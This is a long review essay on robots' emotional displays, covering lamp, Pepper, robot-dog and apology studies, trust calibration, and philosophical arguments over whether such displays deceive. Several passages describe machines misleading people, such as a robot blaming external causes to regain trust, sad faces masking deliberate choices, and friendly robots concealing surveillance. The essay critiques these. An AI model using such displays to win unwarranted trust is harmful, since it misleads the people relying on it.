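*F* measures whether the lamp achieves its practical goal, such as lighting the right page. *E* measures how well its movement expresses intention, attention, attitude or emotion. The weight *γ* (gamma) sets how much expression counts. When *γ* is zero, only *F* counts. Hu and colleagues suggest that the best weight may depend on the task and the user. The dispute over homes, farms and security work is partly about how large *γ* should be. Researchers and animators designed the experiment's movements by hand, so it compared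 some expression with none and did not measure the best amount.

| Task | Plain version | Expressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting a photograph | Follows the user's gestures | Leans towards the object and looks back at the user |
| Projecting instructions | Moves into place and projects a video | Also shows curiosity about the user's work |
| Reaching too far | Stretches to its limit and reports the error | Hesitates, strains and shakes its head before reporting it |
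| Reminding the user to drink | Points at the cup and speaks | Also pushes the cup over and looks at the user |
| Conversation | Speaks | Also looks at the user, dances with excitement and hangs its head |
| Playing music | Keeps still | Dances to the beat |

The team collected usable ratings from 21 people in its own organisation. They watched an expressive and a plain version of every task and rated the lamp from 0 to 100 on six qualities, including intelligence, engagement and their willingness to interact with it. The expressive lamp averaged 56 and the plain one 29. In the last three tasks, which the team classed as social, the expressive version scored significantly higher on all six qualities. In the first three, which it classed as practical, ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly for intelligence, engagement or willingness to interact.

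Viewers' comments help explain the pattern. One viewer found the photography lamp less "predictable" when it moved expressively, another found it less "steady", and a third wanted only the movements the task required. When the lamp strained to reach a distant spot, one person thought the effort looked fake. The dancing lamp could be more expressive because, as one viewer pointed out, nobody needed a fast response from it. The plain lamp drew complaints in the social tasks, where one person found its stillness in conversation "kinda creepy" and another felt that the lamp giving the drink reminder did not care whether the person drank.

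These results support the modest claim that expression is more welcome where it doesn't interfere with the job. They are weaker evidence that people want emotion in social tasks. In the music task, people compared a dancing lamp with one that didn't move at all. In the drink task, the expressive lamp also helped by pushing the cup closer. Much of the expression consisted of looking at things, which conveys attention more than emotion. The overall significance test also appears to have treated some 750 ratings per version as independent, although they all came from 21 people. The 27-point gap is large, but 21 colleagues are a narrow basis for predicting what the public would like, especially since the older participants liked the expressive lamp less.

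*Towards Shared Embodied Intelligence in Humanoid Robots through Optimization Development and Testing* (Sartore, Elobaid and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, of 850 people from industry and healthcare, about ergoCub, a humanoid that helps people lift loads. Both groups most often preferred a simplified face (36% in manufacturing and 41% in healthcare), and 24% of each preferred an emoji face. These preferences about style don't establish when the face should look sad, so the same face could still need different emotions in a factory and on a ward. In the team's lifting tests, the robot's face showed how much strain the work was putting on the human partner's lower back. Even if people like the face, how useful this signal is depends on how accurate the strain estimate is.

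### Fitting and justified

An emotion is fitting when people judge that it suits the occasion. Showing it is justified when there are good enough reasons to do so, considering its effects on the people present and whether it misleads them. If a shop robot looks disappointed when a customer puts back an expensive coat, the disappointment fits the refusal, but it also serves to sell the coat to someone who has decided against it. A drone at a wedding should display alarm if one of its rotors is failing, even though the alarm would spoil the mood and guests who did not know about the rotor might call it inappropriate.

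How strongly people's approval supports a display of emotion depends on what the display is for. Approval is the strongest evidence for greetings and apologies, which mostly need to meet people's expectations. It is weak evidence for displays of a machine's condition, since someone who likes a drone's calm manner can't see how charged its battery is. It is weaker still when a machine implies that it has feelings, because people can approve of something false. Rules based only on whether people find a display appropriate would have the same limits.

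A defender of displays could answer with Fischer's own argument. If everyone takes a robot's "sorry" as good manners, as they do the recorded apology on a train, then nobody is misled and approval is justification enough. This works only where people do take it that way, and *EmoACT* (2025), a paper on a system that gives robots emotions, offers some evidence that they don't always. People often rated a robot that displayed emotions higher than an unemotional version on its capacity to feel pain, pleasure and joy, which the paper treats as a success. Some of them may have been rating the character the robot was playing, but even that goes beyond taking the display as good manners.

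In *Study of the Importance of Adequacy to Robot Verbal and Non Verbal Communication* (2012), participants imagined that a robot had recommended a film they then disliked. They watched it say "I'm really sorry" with an apologetic, a nearly neutral or a joyful gesture, and judged whether the reply was credible and sincere. Even though they were asked about sincerity, their judgments can show which gesture best matches the words, but not whether the robot feels any regret.

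One viewer of Hu's lamp said that its reminder to drink water might have been annoying without the playfulness, and Hu and colleagues count more acceptable interruptions as a benefit of expressive movement. But playfulness has no bearing on whether the person needs water, and it would presumably also make an interruption to advertise a soft drink more acceptable.

People also tend to rate pleasant emotions more favourably. *Emotional Expression in Low-Degrees-of-Freedom Robots* reports that people who watched clips of Reachy Mini, a small robot with antennae, rated its amusement 5.20 for warmth on average and its anger 2.29. The clips showed the emotions without a situation, so the scores could not reflect whether amusement or anger was appropriate. If a company tuned its robots to such scores, they would show amusement even when it was inappropriate, such as during a fire.

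People's stated opinions of a machine may also fail to predict how they treat it. *The Emotional Dilemma* (2023) describes a game in which a person and a robot could entrust coins to each other. People found the emotional robot livelier than the unemotional one but cooperated with it less. The paper links the lower cooperation to the negative emotions the robot aroused in them.

In most studies of appropriateness, participants had no real stake in what the robot did. They imagined a year's supply of chocolate, watched a delivery that was not theirs, or saw a stranger talk to a lamp. The visitors who met the two Keepons faced real robots, but only for one short greeting each and with nothing to lose. A film can show whether an expression looks right at first sight, but not whether people will tolerate the delay it adds when they are in a hurry, or whether its novelty will wear off. One of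 Hu's viewers expected the lamp's show of effort to be acceptable the first time and then lose its appeal. Leaving the lamp in people's homes for several months, with a switch to turn off its expressive movements, would test that prediction.

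## How emotional displays change trust

People can trust a machine's competence, as when they believe a robot will find the right box. They can also trust its goodwill, or at least treat it as though it had some, as when they believe it would slow down rather than risk hurting them. Either kind of trust can fall without the other. *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) reports that failures of competence mainly reduced people's trust in a robot's performance, while failures of integrity mainly reduced their moral trust in it.

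A robot's smile or sad voice mostly suggests goodwill. It doesn't show whether the robot has counted boxes correctly, unless a designer has linked the display to the robot's accuracy. The risk is that people who warm to a robot will also start to believe its counts.

Researchers can measure trust by asking people how much they trust a robot or by watching whether they rely on it. Lee and See's distinction between attitude and behaviour suggests that the two methods may give different results. In *ExpressMM* (2026), people who watched a demonstration of an expressive robot found it useful, but gave mixed answers about whether they would rely on it themselves.

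Even a direct measure of reliance can't show whether people were right to rely on the machine. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) describes trust as calibrated when a system's trustworthiness causes it, but notes that researchers often measure calibration by counting how many of the system's predictions people follow. A high count is desirable only if the predictions are accurate.

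### When more trust makes people less accurate

An invented example shows why. A warehouse worker who works alone picks the right part 80% of the time. A robot now suggests a part for each order, and the worker accepts 60% of its suggestions. After the manufacturer gives the robot a friendly face, the worker accepts 90%. The worker can't tell good suggestions from bad ones, and falls back on their own judgement whenever they reject one. Their joint accuracy is then:

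joint accuracy = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *p*

Here *a* is the share of suggestions the worker accepts, *r* is the robot's accuracy and *p* is the worker's accuracy alone.

| Robot's accuracy | Worker accepts 60% | Worker accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 93.5% |
| 70% | 74% | 71% |

The same face raises accuracy by 4.5 percentage points with the better robot and lowers it by 3 points with the worse one. A questionnaire might show the same rise in trust in both cases.

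The effect of the face depends on whether the robot is more accurate than the person using it. If a new employee who is right only half the time used the 70% robot, the face would raise their joint accuracy from 62% to 68%. The same face on the same robot can therefore mislead an expert and help a beginner at the same task. The calculation counts every mistake equally, although one wrong part may delay a parcel and another may go into a brake.

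### When an expressive robot makes mistakes

*Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior* (Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues, 2026) tested how a robot's errors and expressiveness together affect trust. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, gestured and nodded with half of the men, and stayed motionless with the rest. Each man had two faultless interactions with Pepper, then a third in which it made mistakes.

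In Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the men imagined that they were stranded on a desert island and chose one of three items to help them survive. Pepper then argued for an item they had not chosen. They also ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change their ranking. In the faulty interaction, Pepper made irrelevant remarks, gave illogical reasons, interrupted people and asked them to repeat themselves.

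The team measured reported trust with surveys, and influence by how often the men changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion. They also tracked activity at the front of the brain with a forehead sensor and measured oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding, in saliva samples.

Errors reduced people's trust in Pepper and its influence on them, whether the robot was animated or still. The researchers calculated that its influence fell by more than half. In the animated condition, errors also increased activity in two brain regions, one that monitors broken expectations and one that helps people infer what others intend. Higher oxytocin was associated with lower trust, most strongly when the animated robot made mistakes. The team therefore suspects that the hormone was part of a wary response to a partner that had broken social rules.

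Accounts of the study differ on how much expressiveness added to the loss of trust. According to the paper's abstract, expressive design can make errors "disproportionately damaging to trust", and George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports a faster and more dramatic decline with the animated robot. But Drexel reports that stated trust dropped sharply for both versions, and that the loss of trust affected people's decisions only with the animated robot. In their own summary, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) stress the change in how people's brains handled the errors. In all these accounts, animation did not protect Pepper from the consequences of its mistakes.

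The biological explanation is more tentative because the sequence from brain activity to oxytocin, lower trust and less influence comes from exploratory analyses, and correlations among 50 men can't establish that one step caused the next. In the main design, the errors also came last, when people may have been tired or bored. Further analyses with the order varied only weakly supported the oxytocin pattern. Ayaz and colleagues also acknowledge that the study included only young men and one robot design.

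Pepper's nods and gestures showed attention more than emotion, so the study is only indirect evidence about happy or sad displays. It also doesn't show that the men trusted Pepper too little after its errors. People should take less advice from an adviser that starts to argue illogically, and we can't tell from the tasks whether the men overreacted, because a ranking of paintings by personal taste has no correct answer.

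### When an attentive robot keeps its influence

Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, found that an attentive manner protected people's trust in a robot when it made errors. Eighty students took turns with a robot dog to search for cubes hidden outdoors, some of which carried the key to a coded message. For half of the students the dog searched well, and for the other half it found only one useful cube. In each half, the dog was attentive to some students and unresponsive to others. The attentive dog followed the student closely, ran and hopped when they found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when they did not.

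Each student then solved nine puzzles by choosing the missing shape in a pattern. Before the student answered each one, the dog stood beside its own choice. Its first three answers were right, but five of the later ones were wrong. The researchers counted how often students gave the same wrong answer as the dog.

Among students whose dog had searched badly, those with the attentive dog copied more of its wrong answers than those with the unresponsive one, though the statistical evidence was borderline (*p* = 0.05). They also reported more trust in the dog's competence, and this difference was much clearer (*p* < 0.001). On both measures, the attentive dog that searched badly did about as well as the dogs that had searched well. One student trusted it because "it made me feel that I could count on it". Another took its ability to sense people as a sign that it was sophisticated and reliable.

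Students trusted the attentive dog as much as a competent one, even though the experimenters had told everyone that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes.

Manor and colleagues see this effect as useful. They suggest that a robotic arm in a warehouse could lean towards workers, look at them and make cheerful gestures to keep their trust despite occasional errors. That could be reasonable if the arm is usually right, or if workers would otherwise abandon a machine that is about to improve. But the dog was wrong on most of the puzzles, so the students who followed it gave wrong answers. They overtrusted it, and a manufacturer could deliberately use the same technique to make up for a poor product.

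Students also followed the robot dog's wrong answers when it had searched well, even if it had ignored the students. Finding cubes is poor evidence of skill at abstract puzzles. People who rightly trust a machine at one task can trust it too much at another. Attentiveness was an even worse reason to trust the dog, because it was not evidence of skill at either task.

The experiment can't show which part of the dog's behaviour mattered. It tested following someone, staying close, dancing and hanging its head all together, so the dances may have contributed little. Wrong answers to the puzzles also had no serious consequences, and a student might have checked the dog's answer more carefully if a mistake had cost money.

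The results with Pepper probably differed partly because it made a different kind of error. The dog did its job badly but remained considerate, and some students sympathised with it because they missed cubes too. Pepper interrupted people and argued illogically, which undermined the impression its nods had given that it was paying attention. Pepper also behaved faultlessly for two interactions before it went wrong, whereas the dog that searched poorly did so from the start. Manor and colleagues cite earlier work in which trust fell further when a reliable robot became unreliable than when a robot failed consistently. These explanations are conjectures, because the two studies also differed in their robots, tasks and measures.

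### Apologies and sad faces

A designer can have a robot show regret after it makes a mistake. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, using 30 students at Virginia Tech and a four-legged robot with an arm, a small screen and a speaker. In one task, the robot fetched foam bricks for a wall the student was building. In the other, it went to a storage area and reported how many bricks were left. The setting imitated construction work, but without the noise, traffic or pressure of a building site.

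In each task, the robot first succeeded, showed a glad face and gave a brief spoken confirmation. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. The students repeatedly filled in a 14-item trust questionnaire, scored from 0 to 100.

| Moment | Fetching bricks | Counting bricks |
|---|---|---|
| After success and the glad display | 76.5 | 74.2 |
| After failure | 57.0 | 54.1 |
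| After the sad face and apology | 65.6 | 61.8 |
| After a short pause | 65.2 | 61.0 |

Trust fell by 19.5 points when the robot failed to fetch bricks and rose by 8.6 points after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In the counting task, trust recovered 38% of the loss.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the sad face, because every student also heard the apology and the request for a second chance. Any of the three could have produced the recovery. No group had a robot that failed and then did nothing, so some trust might have returned simply because the first shock had passed. Trust did not rise further during the short pause after the apology, which is slight evidence against an effect of time, but an early recovery could have finished by then. The effect of the glad display is unclear for a similar reason. Trust rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after the robot first completed a task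 and looked pleased, but the success alone might have caused the rise.

A better experiment would randomly assign people to four groups that receive a face, an apology, both or neither, and question them all after the same delay. The group that receives neither would show how much trust returns by itself.

The questionnaire also mixed trust in the robot's goodwill with trust in its competence. Students rated whether the robot was friendly or pleasant on some items, and whether it was reliable or predictable on others. After the apology in the fetching task, scores for warmth returned to the high 70s, while scores for competence rose only from the low 50s to the low 60s. Much of the "recovered trust" therefore came from students finding the apologetic robot pleasant.

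The experiment can't show whether the rest of the recovery was deserved, because the failures were scripted and the robot had no natural error rate to compare with the scores. The robot did nothing between the failure and the apology to show that it could do the job, so a rise of about ten points in the competence scores looks unjustified. But the students may have overreacted to a single failure, in which case the apology would have brought their trust closer to the right level.

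After the robot had failed and apologised once, 90% of the students would give it another chance at a similar task, but only 63% would after a second failure and apology. Several of the students most sceptical of robots said that immediate action would be more useful than an apology amid the noise and time pressure of construction. Naderi and colleagues recommend combining an apology with corrective action or evidence, such as a photo of the bricks the robot counted. A photo is the better way to repair trust because the worker can use it to check the count, so it restores trust only if the count was right.

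### How well trust repair works

Naderi's experiment did not compare attempts to repair trust with making no attempt, but other research has. *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust* (Hindi, 2025) describes a meta-analysis by Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan, which combined the results of 22 studies that made this comparison, with 3,763 participants in total. Apologies and explanations worked best, but the overall effect of repair attempts was so small that Esterwood called it "not practically meaningful". Some of the 44% and 38% recoveries would therefore probably have happened without an apology. Because the result is an average over many robots and errors, repair may still work well in some cases.

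*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises evidence that apologies, explanations and promises all become less effective at restoring trust as failures accumulate. *Robot Broken Promise?* reports an online study in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had given a general apology. This reaction is sensible because the second failure showed both that the robot was unreliable and that its promise was worthless.

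The reason a machine gives for its failure also affects whether people trust it again. *Trust violations due to error or choice* (2025) describes an experiment in which a partner led people into a hazard. When the partner said it had failed to detect the threat, people's trust in its ability, benevolence and integrity recovered. When it said it had chosen the fastest route despite knowing the risk, only trust in its ability recovered. The results were the same for human and robotic partners. A sad face might make a robot's deliberate choice look like an accident, which would restore trust in its goodwill when people had good reason to doubt it.

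*When Robots Say No* (2025) cites a navigation experiment in which robots regained the most trust by blaming external factors. If a wet floor caused the failure, people should know, because the robot may work well on a dry one. But a robot programmed to regain as much trust as possible would blame the floor even when the floor wasn't the cause.

### Displays that don't raise trust

Emotional displays can also make people rely less on a trustworthy machine. In the coin game from *The Emotional Dilemma*, 41 people played 16 rounds against NICO, a humanoid robot. In each round, the person and the robot entrusted each other with one to ten coins, then each decided whether to return or keep the coins they had received. Returned coins doubled in value. One version of NICO cheered and looked happy when people returned its coins, and said "Owww" and looked sad when they kept them. The other version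 stayed neutral.

People entrusted an average of 6.38 coins to the emotional robot and 6.88 to the neutral one. They returned the emotional robot's coins in 71% of rounds and the neutral robot's in 82%, and reported more anxiety with the emotional robot. Both versions returned people's coins in every round except the eighth, so people usually gained by entrusting more. The emotional display therefore made people trust a fairly reliable partner too little. But the difference of half a coin is small, and the analysis appears to have treated rounds played by the same person as independent, which would make the result look more certain than it is.

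*People's dispositional cooperative tendencies towards robots* (Hsieh and Cross, 2022) found no such overall effect in a similar game. It was a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before the researchers collected their data, so a disappointing result was less likely to go unpublished. Sixty people played against a small robot called Cozmo that first showed no emotion, then anger, then sadness. Hsieh and Cross predicted that cooperative people would help a sad robot and withdraw from an angry one, and that competitive people would do the opposite, but neither prediction held. People who had cooperated with the unexpressive robot went on cooperating, and the others mostly didn't. In an exploratory analysis, people who correctly recognised the sad and angry displays cooperated less overall.

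Hsieh and Cross also review online games in which emotional displays did increase cooperation. The virtual characters showed joy after both sides had cooperated and guilt after making a selfish move. Such displays may work because they help the other player predict what the character will do next. Guilt suggests that it won't be selfish again, whereas sadness at losing is compatible with almost any strategy. But when researchers gave a humanoid robot a similar set of emotions, its 14 human partners found it friendlier but didn't cooperate more. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect.

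People prefer pleasant displays, and *In robot we trust?* (2023) reports that people also judged a robot more trustworthy when it showed positive emotions than when it showed negative ones. The study used ratings and physiological measures, not a task in which people had to rely on the robot.

People may even prefer an expressive robot that they know to be worse at its job. In *Believing in BERT*, Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues (2016) had people make omelettes with a humanoid assistant. Participants preferred an expressive version of the robot, even though it took considerably longer and made more errors than a version that was less expressive. This preference need not be a mistake, since a few extra minutes of cooking may be worth it for good company. The results also suggested that people might lie to avoid hurting the robot's feelings. If customers did so in a survey, the manufacturer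 would overestimate how well the robot worked.

### Matching the display to the machine's ability

*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) argues that designers should match a robot's social cues to its real abilities rather than try to win as much trust as possible. It finds that today's approachable designs have many ways to suggest warmth and competence but no common way to show a robot's limits. It proposes showing those limits with standard signals that people could learn once and recognise on any robot, as they do with traffic lights.

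An emotional display could be one of these signals if it changed with the likelihood of a mistake. Suppose the 70% robot in the invented warehouse example hesitates and looks doubtful when it is unsure. The worker then accepts 90% of its right suggestions but only 30% of its wrong ones, and still picks the right part 80% of the time after rejecting a suggestion. Their joint accuracy is:

0.7 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) + 0.3 × (0.7 × 0.8) = 85.4%

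This is better than the 71% they achieved with the friendly face and the 80% the worker achieved alone. The robot is no more accurate than before, but the worker now has a reason to reject some of its mistakes.

The improvement depends on whether the robot can tell when it is likely to be wrong. A robot trained to recognise parts under bright lights may misidentify them in a dim aisle without detecting any uncertainty. It would still look confident, and a worker who had learned to trust its expressions would have less reason to check the part.

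## Whether displays deceive people about what machines feel

Emotional displays can mislead people about how well a robot does its job, as when a worker trusts a confident-looking robot too much. Someone who comforts a sad-looking robot may also be misled about whether it feels anything. Several philosophers and roboticists object to emotional displays for this second reason alone, even when the robot works well.

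### The argument and its premises

The philosopher Robert Sparrow raised the objection in 2002 and returned to it with Linda Sparrow in a 2006 article on robots that care for old people. *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2020) defends a broader version. The combined argument has five steps.

1. A machine displays an emotion.
2. The machine does not feel that emotion.
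3. The display leads some people to believe that it does.
4. Causing a false belief is deception, even if nobody intended it.
5. Deceiving people in this way is wrong.

Whether displays of emotion make people believe that machines have feelings is a question of fact. Sorell and Draper count a robot as deceptive only if its design makes people take it for a real human or animal, which rarely happens. Paro, a furry robot seal, can comfort older people without anyone thinking it is a real seal. Sharkey and Sharkey reply that Paro can still create an illusion of sentience, meaning the ability to have experiences such as pleasure and pain. They are right to separate the two beliefs, because a woman may know that Paro runs on a battery and still think it enjoys her stroking it. To find out how many people think so, researchers would have to ask them whether Paro enjoys being stroked, rather than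 whether it is a real seal.

Many definitions of deception require an intention to deceive, and the makers of Paro wanted only to relieve stress. Sharkey and Sharkey focus instead on the person who ends up with the false belief. The viceroy butterfly intends nothing, but birds leave it alone because it looks like the inedible monarch. Toy makers design baby dolls for children, but some people with dementia mistake a doll for a real baby, try to feed it and offer it their bed. These people believe something false even if we reserve the word "deception" for deliberate acts. Intention matters more for blame. A toy maker who never imagined such a customer has an excuse, but a company that knows how people respond to its robot and keeps selling it unchanged does not.

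One reason for calling the deception wrong, which Sparrow gives, is that people have a duty to see the world as it is. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs his reasoning from the 2006 article. People want someone to care about them, and a robot cannot, so it can make its owner feel loved only by giving the owner a false picture of the world. On this view the comfort is objectionable even if it does no further damage. The Sparrows called a failure to see the world accurately a "(minor) moral failure", which seems harsh on a person with dementia who cannot help it. The same duty would apply to someone who overestimates how much their cat loves them.

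Sharkey and Sharkey instead judge a deception by its effects on individuals and society. They worry that babies left with robots will not bond with their carers, and that families will visit an old person less because a robot keeps her company. They also worry that people will give robots jobs that require more understanding than the robots have. For example, a robot childminder might be unable to detect whether a child picking up scissors is going to use them for a craft project or poke them into a toaster.

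The evidence about children is indirect, because nobody could ethically leave babies with robots to see what happened. It comes from studies of Romanian orphanages and of young monkeys that grew up with wire or cloth "mothers". Those children and monkeys went without normal care, so the studies show the harm of neglect but provide little evidence about a robot that plays with a child for half an hour a day.

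In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2021) also weighs effects, and considers a system that pretends to care deceptive and therefore problematic unless its benefits outweigh the deception. This view is more plausible than Sparrow's duty, but it can't justify condemning emotional displays in general, because we have to weigh the harms and benefits for each robot and the people around it.

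### Signals and performances

In *Are emotional robots deceptive?* (2012), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh divides the charge of deception into three claims: that robots intend to deceive, that their emotions are not real, and that they pretend to be a kind of thing they are not. He answers the first by saying that today's robots are not conscious and so intend nothing, while their designers usually just want people to accept the robots. On the second, he points out that emotions in films and games are also artificial, and audiences happily engage with them. On the third, he argues that a robot can appear as a machine in a laboratory and as a companion at home, and he sees no obvious reason to treat only one of these appearances as the truth.

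Coeckelbergh's comparison with films is good, but his point about appearances is not, because whether a robot suffers when someone shuts it in a cupboard does not depend on whether the cupboard is in a laboratory or a home. He also accuses the critics of paternalism for telling people who enjoy a robot's company that their experience is an illusion. But people who learn that a robot feels nothing remain free to enjoy it, and they can then choose how much time and money to spend on it.

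In later work, which Sharkey and Sharkey discuss, Coeckelbergh compares such robots to a magic show that the designer and the user perform together. Spectators at a magic show know there is a trick. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robots, but expect it to fail for young children and for older people with cognitive limitations. The same robot could therefore deceive some members of a household but not others.

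Another reply treats a display as a signal of what the machine will do next, which can be accurate whether or not the machine feels anything. *The Impact of Partner Expressions on Felt Emotion* (Angelika-Nikita, de Melo and colleagues, 2022) describes how people infer a partner's goals from its expressions, a process the team calls "reverse appraisal". If a partner smiles after both sides have cooperated, people infer that it values cooperation and will probably cooperate again. If it smiles after cheating them, they infer that it will probably cheat again. On this account, a robot's smile after mutual cooperation is honest if the robot goes on cooperating.

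The team's own experiment shows a weakness in this defence. People played 20 rounds of a game for lottery tickets against a computer character. If both players cooperated, each got five points, but a player who betrayed a cooperative partner got seven and left the partner with two. The researchers independently varied whether the character played selfishly or generously and whether it showed a cooperative or a competitive pattern of facial expressions. The players' decisions depended strongly on how the character had played, but their feelings depended far more on its expressions. With the right expressions, a character could exploit people and still make them take more pleasure in cooperating with it. An emotional signal can therefore misrepresent behaviour too, and people may not feel worse as a result.

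The players also believed they were facing another person, so the experiment can't show how they would have felt about a face they knew belonged to a program.

Treating emotional displays as signals works well for the drone that displays tiredness, but it hardly works for a companion robot that says "I will miss you", because nothing the robot does while its owner is away would make that sentence true.

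### Three things a robot can misrepresent

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal*, argues that critics have lumped together deceptions that differ in seriousness. He divides them by what the robot misrepresents.

| Danaher's term | What is misleading | Example |
|---|---|---|
| External state deception | A claim about the world outside the robot | A medical robot exaggerates an illness to sell treatment |
| Superficial state deception | A sign of a capacity or inner state that the robot lacks | A robot whimpers but feels no pain |
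| Hidden state deception | A signal that conceals a capacity the robot has | A robot turns its eyes away while a hidden camera records |

Danaher would judge a robot's false claims about the world by the rules that apply to human liars. His controversial claim is that a false sign of feeling is usually not deception. He argues that nobody can observe another's feelings directly. His partner can judge his love only from his behaviour, and a robot's owner can judge its feelings only in the same way. He concludes that if a robot's behaviour suggests a feeling consistently and completely enough, people are justified in treating the feeling as genuine.

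He calls this view ethical behaviourism. It concerns what counts as good evidence of feelings, not what feelings are. He denies that biology should override behaviour, and points to people with hydrocephalus who lack much of the usual brain tissue but whose feelings nobody doubts. Painted eyes would not convince him that a robot can see, and he would want to know whether its gaze follows people around the room and whether it can describe their clothes.

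People can know what caused a robot's behavior as well as what it did. The Stanford drone flew as though tired only because the experimenter chose exhaustion from a drop-down list. Pain is usually the best explanation for a person's wince, but if a robot winces because an engineer copied human winces, the copying explains the movement, so the wince is much weaker evidence of pain.

Danaher's standard suits people who investigate a robot carefully, and they are the least likely to be misled. He could answer that the drone's behaviour is far from complete, since it does almost nothing else that a tired animal does, but a child who watches it for five minutes sees only the drooping flight.

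Ethical behaviourism would also be an awkward defence for a manufacturer. Danaher thinks people should err towards recognising duties to too many beings rather than too few. If a companion robot cried convincingly enough for its distress to count as genuine, its owner might wrong it by leaving it alone all day. A company can't use the argument to defend the crying and then tell customers they may ignore it.

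Danaher considers concealment the most serious form of deception. He borrows the philosopher Avishai Margalit's distinction between thin relations, such as a purchase, and thick ones, such as friendship, in which shared history and a sense of belonging create duties of loyalty. A company that sells a robot as a friend invites the owner into a thick relation. If the robot then spies on the owner, Danaher regards this as betrayal and not just a breach of contract. The robot's display of affection is part of the wrong, because it encouraged the owner to be less careful around it.

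Berzuk and colleagues object that false signs of ability can be dangerous too, because they lead people to rely on a robot too much. The robot dog experiment supports this objection, since an attentive manner led students to overrate the robot's competence. Danaher's categories still help distinguish kinds of deception, but they don't rank them by harm. A whimper that makes someone late for work is less serious than an understanding nod that persuades a parent to leave a toddler with the robot.

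### Whether telling people is enough

Berzuk's team, which includes roboticists and legal scholars, doubts that a manufacturer could solve the problem of false beliefs by telling people that the robot feels nothing. In medicine, informed consent requires that patients understand what they are agreeing to and decide freely, so giving them the facts isn't enough. For example, a patient who agrees to "tissue removal" may not realise that the surgeon will take out a whole organ.

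Robots add a further difficulty because people may understand the facts and still react emotionally. Berzuk and colleagues note that people become attached to film characters they know do not exist. They also cite evidence that people feel more sympathy for a distressed robot in front of them than for a simulated one on a screen. In another experiment, almost half the participants continued a dull task when a robot urged them to, although they knew they could stop at any time and many thought the robot was broken or mistaken.

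These examples make the worry plausible but don't establish it. The paper is theoretical, and none of its examples compares people told that a robot feels nothing with people who weren't. The participants given the dull task may have obeyed out of deference to the experimenters who set it, without any feeling for the robot. To test the claim directly, researchers could tell half of a group how the robot's display of distress works, then ask everyone whether the robot can feel and measure how long they hesitate before switching it off. If the explanation changed people's answers but not their hesitation, Berzuk's team would be right.

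The paper goes too far when it concludes that social robots "necessarily deceive humans". Someone who pities a robot while knowing that it feels nothing has no false belief, but lacks full control over their reaction. Information can correct a false belief, while an unwanted reaction calls for a weaker display or a switch to turn the display off.

*The Emotional Alignment Design Policy* (Schwitzgebel and Sebo, 2025) describes a robot with an expressive face and voice and a label that reads "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that the robot is sentient. Schwitzgebel and Sebo count this as a flaw, but allow that the design could be acceptable overall, much as fiction is. People weep at the animated film *Grave of the Fireflies* and mourn characters in video games, then return to their ordinary attitudes. The concern is that a robot's owner might not do so, and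 might, for example, buy luxury features for a companion with money that should have paid for a child's emergency dental treatment. Because a household robot stays in the home long after a film would have ended, its owner has fewer chances to return to those ordinary attitudes.

Disclosure also helps only the people who receive and understand it. Berzuk's team discusses an experiment in which an autistic child spent about 15 minutes with NAO, a small humanoid robot, and made more eye contact with it than with his teacher. In everyday use, a parent would accept the terms of such a robot, usually without being able to negotiate them. The child might not understand that the robot can record him or that it can't be his friend. The robot may well help him, but his parent's understanding doesn't correct what he believes about it.

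A robot could in theory constantly remind people that it is a machine, but Fischer, who led the experiments on robot greetings, argues in *Why Collaborative Robots Must Be Social (and even Emotional) Actors* that robots without deceptive social cues are impossible in practice. Berzuk's team likewise accepts some mismatch between how a robot seems and what it is, but suggests that designers avoid misleading people about facts that bear on the decision to use the robot. By that standard, a vacuum cleaner may sound cheerful as long as its voice doesn't make people forget that it carries a camera.

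### Cheerful and sombre stories

van Maris, Zook and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical Considerations of (Contextually) Affective Robot Behaviour*, tried to test the worry about emotional deception by experiment. They first showed 161 people online short videos of Pepper, the humanoid robot, saying "The country Brazil is named after a tree" in a happy, sad or unemotional manner. People rated the robot on a five-point scale from sad to happy, and their ratings clearly distinguished the three manners.

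Forty-eight students then met Pepper in person and heard it tell a story about polar bear cubs. The researchers divided them into four groups of 12.

| Story | Pepper's manner |
|---|---|
| Cheerful | Happy |
| Cheerful | Unemotional |
| Sombre | Sad |
| Sombre | Unemotional |

Neither Pepper's manner nor the story significantly affected the students' mood, their opinion of the robot or their willingness to accept it. The story did affect which emotion students saw in the robot. They rated Pepper's happiness 4.2 on average after the cheerful story and 3.7 after the sombre one. They also no longer distinguished its happy manner from its unemotional one.

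van Maris and colleagues conclude that the story alone can lead people to project an emotion onto a robot, so robots may not need emotional displays to interact successfully. This would matter for the deception argument, because a designer could remove the smile and find that people still saw happiness.

The study's design does not quite support the conclusion. Half of the students who heard the sombre story also saw Pepper act sad, and nobody who heard the cheerful story did. Pepper's sad manner may explain some or all of the half-point difference. The paper doesn't report the fair comparison, which is between the two groups who saw an unemotional Pepper.

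The researchers also infer that emotional deception is a smaller ethical concern than people had expected. But they didn't ask the students whether Pepper felt anything. A student who called the robot sad in the way people call a song sad could give the same rating as one who believed it was suffering. The experiment therefore measured some possible consequences of deception, but not whether the students were deceived. With groups this small, it could also have missed a moderate effect on mood.

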